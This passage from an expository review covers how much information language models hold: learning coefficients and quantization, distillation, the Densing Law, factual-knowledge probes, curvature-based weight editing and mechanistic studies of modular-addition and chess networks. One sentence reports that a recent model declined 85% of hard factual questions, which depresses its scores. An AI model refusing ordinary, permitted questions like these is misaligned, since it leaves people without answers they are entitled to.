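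In a regular model with d weights, every weight matters, as both do in the disc example, so λ = d/2. In a singular model, λ is smaller, sometimes much smaller. Urdshals and colleagues use this to extend minimum description length (MDL) to neural networks. They prove that there is a two-part code for n examples that is about λ log n longer than the ideal, compared with (d/2) log n for a regular model. Their code gives the shortest descriptions to functions that fill the most weight space, which matches Wilson's account of why training finds simple solutions. But the proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can reproduce their source exactly, and neither assumption fits language models well.

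The theory also makes a prediction about quantization. If rounding the weights must not raise the loss by more than ε, each weight needs about

b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

A network with a higher learning coefficient should therefore need a finer grid.

### Testing the prediction on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. They used copies from steps 2,000 to 90,000 of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each copy, they found the smallest n_q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

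To estimate λ, they moved the weights around near w* using random noise and training steps, with a penalty for moving far from w*, and measured how much the average loss rose. If many directions have no effect on the loss, it rises only a little and the estimate is low. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end chip.

Within each model, the required n_q rose almost linearly with the estimated λ over much of training. A straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), although the fits left out some of the saved copies. The models needed finer grids as training went on, so they became harder to compress.

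This is weaker support for the theory than an R² of 0.98 suggests. Both quantities generally rise during training, and two quantities that rise together often fall close to a line whether or not one determines the other. The formula also makes λ proportional to the number of bits, log₂ n_q, whereas the fits use n_q itself, though the two relationships can look alike over a narrow range. A rise of 0.5 nats is also a generous tolerance, since it lowers the typical probability given to the correct token by about 40%, though Urdshals and colleagues found similar patterns with other tolerances.

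Other ways of compressing the models gave mixed results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly became harder as λ rose, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the trend levelled off late in training. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at higher λ, as the theory predicts, but noise of a fixed size showed no such clear pattern. Removing attention heads at random gave results too uneven to compare with λ.

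Estimates of λ are useful mainly for comparing copies of a model, because they depend on the sampling method's settings and nobody knows the true values for large transformers. No one can yet use an estimated λ in the formula to calculate how many bits a language model contains.

### What additional scale is for

The measurements are relevant to a disagreement about why larger networks perform better. One view, close to Lillicrap and Kording's, is that larger networks hold more of the world's detail. On this view, no clever trick can replace that detail, so a capable network must be irreducibly complex.

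In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 5 billion text tokens had longer requential codes than models trained on the same number of image tokens. Random strings and simple repeating strings produced very short codes. These results suggest that text contains an unusual amount of learnable structure. The total code length of compute-optimal models also grows with their size. Both findings fit the view that detail requires bits, but they don't show that the complexity is irreducible, because every measured length is an upper limit. Some of the length may also come from the architecture. An ordinary transformer that needs the same operation at several depths must store a copy in each layer, while a program could use a loop.

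The opposing view is that scale mainly gives training a larger space to search for simple solutions. Its proponents often cite lottery tickets, which are small subnetworks that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy as the full network. Critics reply that such evidence comes from small image classifiers, or from language models whose restricted training made them poor at predicting text.

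The requential results largely answer this criticism, since they come from transformers trained to predict ordinary text, and the larger ones needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. But developers keep training a large model after it matches a small one's loss, and the code gets longer as the loss falls further.

Critics' main objection is that a well-trained language model leaves no capacity unused. If it can learn a useful general algorithm with a fraction of its weights, it will use the rest to learn more algorithms. When it runs out of algorithms to learn, it can memorise facts, because it can nearly always get better at predicting text from the internet.

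If this claim were true, we would expect both Pythia's growing resistance to quantization and the finding that a language model can lose only about half its weights before its reasoning clearly suffers. But the claim is too strong if it means that the weights are full, because estimates of how much a language model can store are several bits per parameter, and the compute-optimal models used about 1. Small models trained for much longer are probably closer to the limit. For those models, the guarantees from 4-bit quantization were competitive with the requential ones, which suggests that the requential code had lost most of its advantage.

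The second and third views are compatible. A larger model can be simpler than a smaller one at the same loss, but by the end of its training it has usually learned more and has a longer description.

Like epiplexity, these codes don't separate general algorithms from stored facts. A 125-megabyte code might contain 1 megabyte of algorithms and 124 megabytes of names, dates and phrases, or it might be mostly algorithms, which would give a person far more to understand.

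## Which capabilities survive in smaller models

Small models can help separate the algorithms a network has learned from the facts it has stored. A capability with a short description should fit into a small network, while one made up of many unrelated facts should shrink as the number of weights falls.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In ordinary training, a language model gives every possible next token a score, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log of the probability of the token that actually came next. Distillation replaces that single correct token with the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss as

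L_KD = −τ² Σₐ pₐ log qₐ,

where the sum runs over all tokens a, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities after dividing their scores by a number τ, the temperature. This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often mix it with the ordinary loss:

L = (1 − w) L_next + w L_KD,

with a weight w between 0 and 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". In ordinary training, the student learns only that the next word was "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are more likely than others. At temperature τ = 2, these become 69%, 21% and 10%, so the less likely answers count for more. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works. Some credit this extra information about wrong answers, and others think the teacher's probabilities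 just make the training signal less noisy.

Distillation does not remove the disadvantage of being small. For ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues use the formula

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. Unlimited data would remove the term with D, but a model with N parameters would still have a loss of (A/N^α)^γ above the minimum.

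Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens to find the corresponding formula for students. They trained the students only on the teacher's probabilities (w = 1), at a temperature of 1. Their formula predicts a student's loss to within about 1% from the student's size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size matters only through that loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher well.

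Ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data or computing power. Distillation is more efficient when the budget is modest and a teacher already exists. It is therefore a quicker way for a small model to reach about the same limit, as measured by loss.

### Reasoning in small students

On reasoning tasks, small students have come much closer to large models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 671-billion-parameter model that learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek then trained several smaller models on text the larger one had written. This is a looser form of distillation, because the student trains only on the teacher's text and not on the probabilities of alternative words. The students outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions of the same small models.

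According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, at coding and mathematics. Distillation also worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly to a small model. So a small network can hold more reasoning skill than it learns through its own trial and error. Similarly, lottery ticket subnetworks can match a full network, but finding them required training the full network first.

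The students started as Qwen and Llama models, however, so they had already learned grammar, arithmetic and many facts before learning from R1. Minitron, the halved Llama model, had to recover such basic skills by imitating the original model, and it largely failed. Distillation seems better at adding a way of reasoning to a competent small model than at rebuilding the skills that reasoning depends on.

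R1 itself allows a comparison in which size plays no part. DeepSeek built both R1 and an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model, so they have the same number of parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
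| Chinese version of SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% |

Training the model to reason doubled its mathematics score but had little effect on how many factual questions it could answer. The weights could evidently support much better reasoning without storing many more facts.

Small models have continued to improve since then. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Willison's comparison nearly matched far larger ones, and it takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. That size is an upper limit on the description length of the skills the benchmark tests.

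### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models were catching up. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N,

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂, its effective size, is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

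To estimate N̂, Xiao and colleagues trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve relating size to loss on the benchmark answers. These models were too weak to get meaningful scores on most benchmarks, so the researchers used stronger models to fit a second curve relating loss to score. They could then work backwards through both curves to convert any model's score into an effective size, assuming the reference model trains on a trillion tokens.

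The study measured the density of 29 open models on five benchmarks covering exam questions, logic, mathematics and programming. Density rose from below 0.1 for Llama 1 in February 2023 to about 3 for the best models by September 2024, and the highest density available doubled roughly every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University, in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, reports a later version of the study with 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score halves every 3.5 months.

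Part of this trend may reflect training on data that resemble the tests. Xiao and colleagues note that some developers optimise their models too heavily for benchmarks and that many include instruction data in pretraining, which can contaminate the results. Their method can magnify the effect because loss falls slowly as models grow, so a small increase in score can correspond to a large increase in effective size. Because of these problems, they left out instruction-tuned models, but they could not fully correct the scores of the base models.

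Four of the five benchmarks mainly test logic, mathematics or programming, so the law is largely about skills. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, also criticise the study for relying on very small reference models and for not controlling for obvious alternative explanations, such as developers putting more and more computing power into small models.

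Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the trend to more and better training data. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Pythia's growing resistance to quantization and the lengthening requential codes suggest that longer training also puts more information into each weight. Halving the number of parameters therefore doesn't necessarily halve the number of bits of information in the model.

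The gains also did not come mainly from compressing large models. Among the pruned or distilled models Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original model. They suspect that developers did not train the others for long enough.

### Puzzles and very small networks

Much smaller networks can solve some reasoning puzzles. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge of the world.

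Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% in the harder second version, outperforming many large language models of the time. It applies its two layers repeatedly, each time revising a draft answer and a set of working notes. It also attempts many altered versions of each puzzle, such as ones with rotated grids or swapped colours, and takes the most common answers.

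CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses a network with about 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it trains a new network from scratch on that puzzle alone to find a short description of the grids, in the sense of minimum description length (MDL). This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

At 16 bits per weight, these networks take up about 14 megabytes and 150 kilobytes. They need so little storage partly because they do more computation when they run, as the minimax method does in chess. The designers also built some of their knowledge into the networks' structure instead of storing it in the weights. Liao and Gu, for example, designed CompressARC to treat rotated and recoloured grids alike.

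These results show that a moderately good puzzle solver can have a short description. They are weaker evidence about broad capability, because each network does only one kind of task. The Tiny Recursive Model also solves Sudoku and mazes, but only after separate training for each.

### How many facts fit in a model

A person can work out how to solve a new puzzle, but not the year a particular museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) calls a fact incompressible if it can't be derived from other facts or from regularities in language. Even such facts have some regularity. If a museum must have opened between 1500 and 2025, the year takes about 9 bits to specify, not the 32 bits a computer might use to store a number, but no encoding can get it much below 9.

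Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a network can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, using models trained on invented facts. John Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, using a method that separates memorisation from generalisation. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store 14 to 25 billion bits, enough for roughly 1.6 to 2.8 billion opening years if it stored nothing else. Another study that Li cites estimated that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

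To test whether better training could overcome this limit, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. A question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answers it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter one does not. A later check removed 89 ambiguous or wrong questions. A model's score, A, is its average share of correct answers across the seven tiers.

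Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + constant.

Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points to the score, and this log-linear fit accounts for 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicts the score better (R² = 0.67) than the number of parameters used for each token (R² = 0.41), as one would expect if facts are spread over all the experts.

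The high R² is partly due to how Li chose the questions, keeping those that larger models could answer and smaller ones could not, and dropping those that showed the reverse. This selection favours a strong relationship with size, even though the fit hardly changes when each model's score is predicted from the others. The trend over time is better evidence, because Li did not choose the questions to produce that trend.

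For that test, Li used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and fitted

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months.

If factual knowledge followed the Densing Law, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.29 points per month. The estimate was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there was no detectable gain. Li also calculated the monthly gain at a fixed size on several standard benchmarks:

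| Benchmark | Models | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a given size improved faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. Some of the gain on GPQA may come from training on similar questions, but that alone would not easily explain why scores on SimpleQA, which is also public, barely changed. However, the SimpleQA comparison includes only ten models.

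Letting models reason before answering didn't help much either. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, it raised scores on Li's questions by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest for questions of medium difficulty and disappeared for the hardest. Reasoning may help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

Sturb and LawrenceC checked the first version of Li's study and found serious problems. Li had used the knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to estimate its size at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC corrected the scoring and removed 131 doubtful questions, which cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though they consider neither figure reliable. But the lack of improvement over time held up in every test they tried, including those that allowed for differences between developers and between model families.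 Li has since revised the scoring and reports wide ranges for the sizes of closed models.

The flat trend still leaves room for slow progress. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points, so a gain of 0.33 points per month, the top of Li's interval, would double factual density about every 14 months. Newer models may also store more facts than their scores reflect, because Li counts a refusal as a failure and some recent models refuse far more often than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers may also have had little interest in teaching their models obscure facts. The data rule out progress as rapid as that on reasoning benchmarks, but they don't establish that models have reached the limit of what they can store.

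In Willison's comparison, the Qwen model and its 1.7-trillion-parameter rival have almost equal benchmark scores. If both fall on Li's line, the larger model would still score about 29 percentage points higher on Li's questions.

### Separating memory from reasoning in one model

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) examines whether facts and skills use different weights within a single network, which comparisons between models can't show. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

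The loss on a single memorised passage is very sensitive to weight changes in some directions. These directions differ between passages, so each has little effect on the average loss over a large sample of text. Directions that many inputs rely on still affect the average loss. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore damage memorised passages more than general skills.

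To find the directions for a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the activations entering W and the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss responds to changes there. From these they calculated a set of perpendicular directions vⱼ for the inputs and uᵢ for the outputs, and rewrote the matrix as

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

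The curvature of each piece is approximately gᵢaⱼ, where aⱼ is the average squared activation along vⱼ and gᵢ is the average squared gradient along uᵢ. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and then tested it on several kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
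|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Both kinds of factual question require the model to understand a question and give an answer. The edited model could still do this when the prompt contained the answer, but did worse when it had to recall the answer. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% for naming companies' chief executives, but hardly changed for naming countries' largest cities.

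Mathematics was one of the capabilities that the edit weakened. On harder exam questions, the model's mathematics score dropped from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. In one school problem, the edited model kept the plan for solving it but could no longer do the sum reliably. It wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

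Merullo and colleagues can't say why the model's arithmetic depends on parts of the network with low average curvature. The model may have memorised many individual sums, it may use rules of thumb that each apply to a few sums, or it may have a precise general method that depends on directions other text rarely uses. All three would produce low average curvature, so low curvature is evidence that a part of the network has a narrow use, but not that it stores a fact.

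The logic scores also need careful interpretation. In one example, the original model got a true-or-false expression wrong and the edited model got it right, but both made the same mistake on part of the expression and differed only in how they combined the parts. On a test with two possible answers, a model can also keep much of its score by guessing. The edit did some general damage too, raising the loss on ordinary text by about 0.26 bits per token.

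Image classifiers provide a cleaner test because researchers can control what the network has to memorise. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. After a similar edit, the network reproduced only 3.5% of those labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the same images, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned general rules for recognising these objects and stored the exceptions separately.

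### Skills made of many special cases

The slogan "skills compress, facts do not" is most accurate at the extremes. The space a model needs to store arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts grows in proportion to their number, and three years of better training have not noticeably changed that. Reasoning about information in the prompt needs far less space than developers once used for it. Capabilities between these extremes compress to varying degrees.

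Facts compress when they follow a pattern. Someone who knows how a language forms its plurals needs to memorise only the exceptions. Li excluded questions whose answers a model could work out, so his results do not cover all knowledge. They also don't show what fraction of a large model's weights store arbitrary facts, which we would need to know to split a 125-megabyte code into facts and algorithms.

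Skills are hard to compress when they consist of many special cases. Strong Go play may be like this, as Lillicrap and Kording argued. Programming may be too, because it involves thousands of libraries, each with its own conventions and faults. If a model is largely a collection of small skills, as some researchers believe, its skills may need almost as much space as a long list of facts. Small models' success on benchmarks doesn't rule this out, because a benchmark tests only some of those skills and a few billion weights can hold many of them.

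A skill can have a short description even if a particular network hasn't learned it in a compact form. A program for adding numbers takes only a few lines, but OLMo's arithmetic relied on parts of the network that behaved more like memory than like general reasoning. If OLMo adds using a large set of narrow rules, an accurate description of how it adds would be long.

A distilled student model need not be easier to interpret than its teacher. It has fewer weights, but it may have to represent nearly as many features with fewer neurons, which would increase superposition. Pruning also gives some reason for doubt, since the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers had as many components as before. Because the distillation loss compares only outputs, a student can also match its teacher's answers by a different method, and then even a complete explanation of the student would not explain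 the teacher.

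## Two narrow tasks, modular addition and chess

A network that does only one thing is easier to study than a language model, because researchers know exactly what it has to compute. Modular addition has a one-line formula, but nobody knows a short formula that quickly picks strong chess moves. Researchers have studied the internals of networks for both tasks, and they understand the addition networks much better.

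### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 11 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up about 900 kilobytes, while a table of all 12,769 answers would take up about 11 kilobytes.

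The network trained on 30% of the sums. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that a general method had been forming alongside the memorised answers since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never switched to the general method.

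The general method treats each number as an angle. Pick a whole number k, called the frequency, and give the number a the angle

A = 360° × k × a / 113.

Adding 113 to a turns the angle through k full circles, which leaves it in the same place, so adding angles wraps around in the right way. The network doesn't store the angle itself but its cosine and sine. The attention and MLP layers combine those of the two inputs using the school identities

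cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The last step gives each possible answer c, with angle C, the score

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take the sum 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. At frequency 14, the numbers are:

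| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.1° | 0.341 | 0.940 |
| 80 | 328.1° | 0.849 | −0.528 |
| 50 + 80 | 38.2° | 0.786 | 0.619 |

The first identity gives the cosine in the bottom row: 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786. The angle for 17 is also 38.2°, so 17 gets a score of 1. But 25 gets 0.998, because it is eight steps further on, which at this frequency is almost a full circle. The other frequencies separate the two answers. At frequency 35, for example, 25 scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 has a total of 5 and 25 has about 1.4.

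### Testing the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights and activations. The weights that encode the input numbers made noticeable use of only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights leading from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

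A network can contain a pattern without using it, so they also altered the network to test whether it used these patterns. When they replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously hurt performance. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. When they deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' output, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

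This is among the best mechanistic explanations of any trained network. A few trigonometric identities and five whole numbers reproduce what 227,000 weights do. However, Nanda and colleagues had shown only that the neurons produce the right products of sines and cosines, and had not explained how the neurons multiply them.

### Other networks, other algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a small change in a network's design leads it to learn a different algorithm. They called the method above the Clock. Its multiplications rely on attention, which can multiply one signal by another. They also trained networks with constant attention, which averages the two inputs, on addition with 59 numbers. These networks also added perfectly, using a method the researchers called the Pizza.

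The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4, and 2 and 8 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and ordinary neurons can easily compute those. The score for answer c becomes

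|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The first factor is that the method can't distinguish the sums of some pairs of numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close enough to cause errors. The networks reduced these errors by using several circles with different frequencies. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

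They also trained networks with various mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. Among networks that used circles, most used the Clock when there was enough ordinary attention and the Pizza when there was little. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and shifted with the width of the network.

Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the figure was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for future work.

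*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how particular frequencies emerge from random starting weights, through a process similar to the one described by the lottery ticket hypothesis.

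All of these networks compute the same function, whose shortest description is a one-line formula. That formula does not determine which algorithm a given network uses, so anyone who wants to know how a network works has to examine that network, even for a task this simple.

### Scoring explanations with proofs

Interventions test an explanation on average, over a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a stricter test, in which the explanation is used to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof and a high bound. Without any understanding of a small network, one can still prove its exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, but that proof is very long. An empty proof is the shortest possible, but it guarantees only that accuracy is at least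 0%.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. They were right 99.92% of the time on average. The mechanism is simple. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the two largest numbers are 60 and 57, 60 gets about 40 times as much weight as 57.

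They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees, and measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Four of the strategies show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
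| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate more of the weights | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy relies on a property of these one-layer networks. Such a network must be right about a sequence of four different numbers if it is right about every four-number sequence that uses at most three of those numbers and keeps the same largest and last numbers. The third strategy uses the fact that small numbers get hardly any attention, so their exact values rarely matter.

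Better understanding also raised the guarantee without making the proof longer. In the third strategy, accounting for which quantities hardly vary raised it from 35% to 70%. Conversely, Gross and colleagues could not find an efficient way to check the copying step, partly, they think, because they did not know how the weights carry it out. The guarantees were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, though closeness of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation even in the strategy with the clearest trend.

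*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. The results so far are discouraging even for these tiny networks, whose mechanism can be stated in one sentence. The proofs that relied most fully on that mechanism guaranteed an accuracy of at most 70%, while the true accuracy was above 99.9%.

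### Why small errors add up

Most of the gap comes from small terms that the explanation leaves out. The attention scores in these networks are the product of four grids of weights. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so ignoring everything else would cause little error. But a short proof should avoid multiplying out the grids in full. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each grid separately, which left a small error in each. A proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

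The error in an explanation can grow quickly with the number of small terms it leaves out. Suppose it omits 100 terms, each of which can shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the terms mostly cancel and the total shift is typically about 0.1. If they all go the same way, the total is 1. With 10,000 terms, the typical shift is about 1 and the worst case is 100.

Ruling out the worst case requires a reason why the errors don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason exists. If so, a large network could have a short explanation that is accurate in practice but can't be turned into a short guarantee. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behaviour, which would be enough for many purposes but wouldn't rule out rare failures.

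### What the neurons do

The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP layer, the part researchers find hardest to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the proof method to the MLP layer of Pizza networks. Earlier researchers had tried every input to show what this layer computes, and Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how it computes this.

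Their answer is that the neurons carry out numerical integration, the school method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Let S be half the sum of the two input angles, and let φ be a phase, an offset that differs from neuron to neuron. When the input signal is positive, each neuron computes ReLU(cos(S + φ)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its output weights multiply this by cos(C + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons is close to the integral

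∫ ReLU(cos(S + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2S − C),

taken over a full circle. Since 2S = A + B, this is the score that the algorithm needs. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

In the trained network, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and the phases were spread fairly evenly, as this account requires. The approximation's actual error was 3% to 5%, but without trying every input, Yip and colleagues could only prove upper limits of 48% to 70%. These limits still carry some information because they are below 100%. The proof had to add the errors together because they had no computationally efficient way to show that a rectangle that is too wide partly cancels out a neighbour that is too narrow.

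The researchers checked the account on 151 networks that differed only in their random starting point and data split. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies examined. The account therefore holds for most of these networks but not all.

They also explained why the Clock formula fitted the network's overall scores better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network's design should produce Pizza scores. The cause was a much weaker signal at twice each neuron's main frequency, which boosts the right answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, the case where the Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at doubled frequencies but thought they played little part in the network's answers. A component that looked negligible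 therefore changed which formula best described the output, even in one of the most closely studied networks in the field.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Nobody has a formula for chess to compare a network with, so researchers have looked for particular mechanisms instead. Leela Chess Zero is an open chess program modelled on AlphaZero, and its neural network normally guides a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network has 109 million weights and proposes a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. A slightly smaller version, without any search, has earned a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess, well above most amateurs.

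Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network considers future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

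Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could take one square's activations from a slightly altered position and insert them while the network processed the original. Replacing the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) in a late-middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive other square had less than a third of this effect on the log-odds scale.

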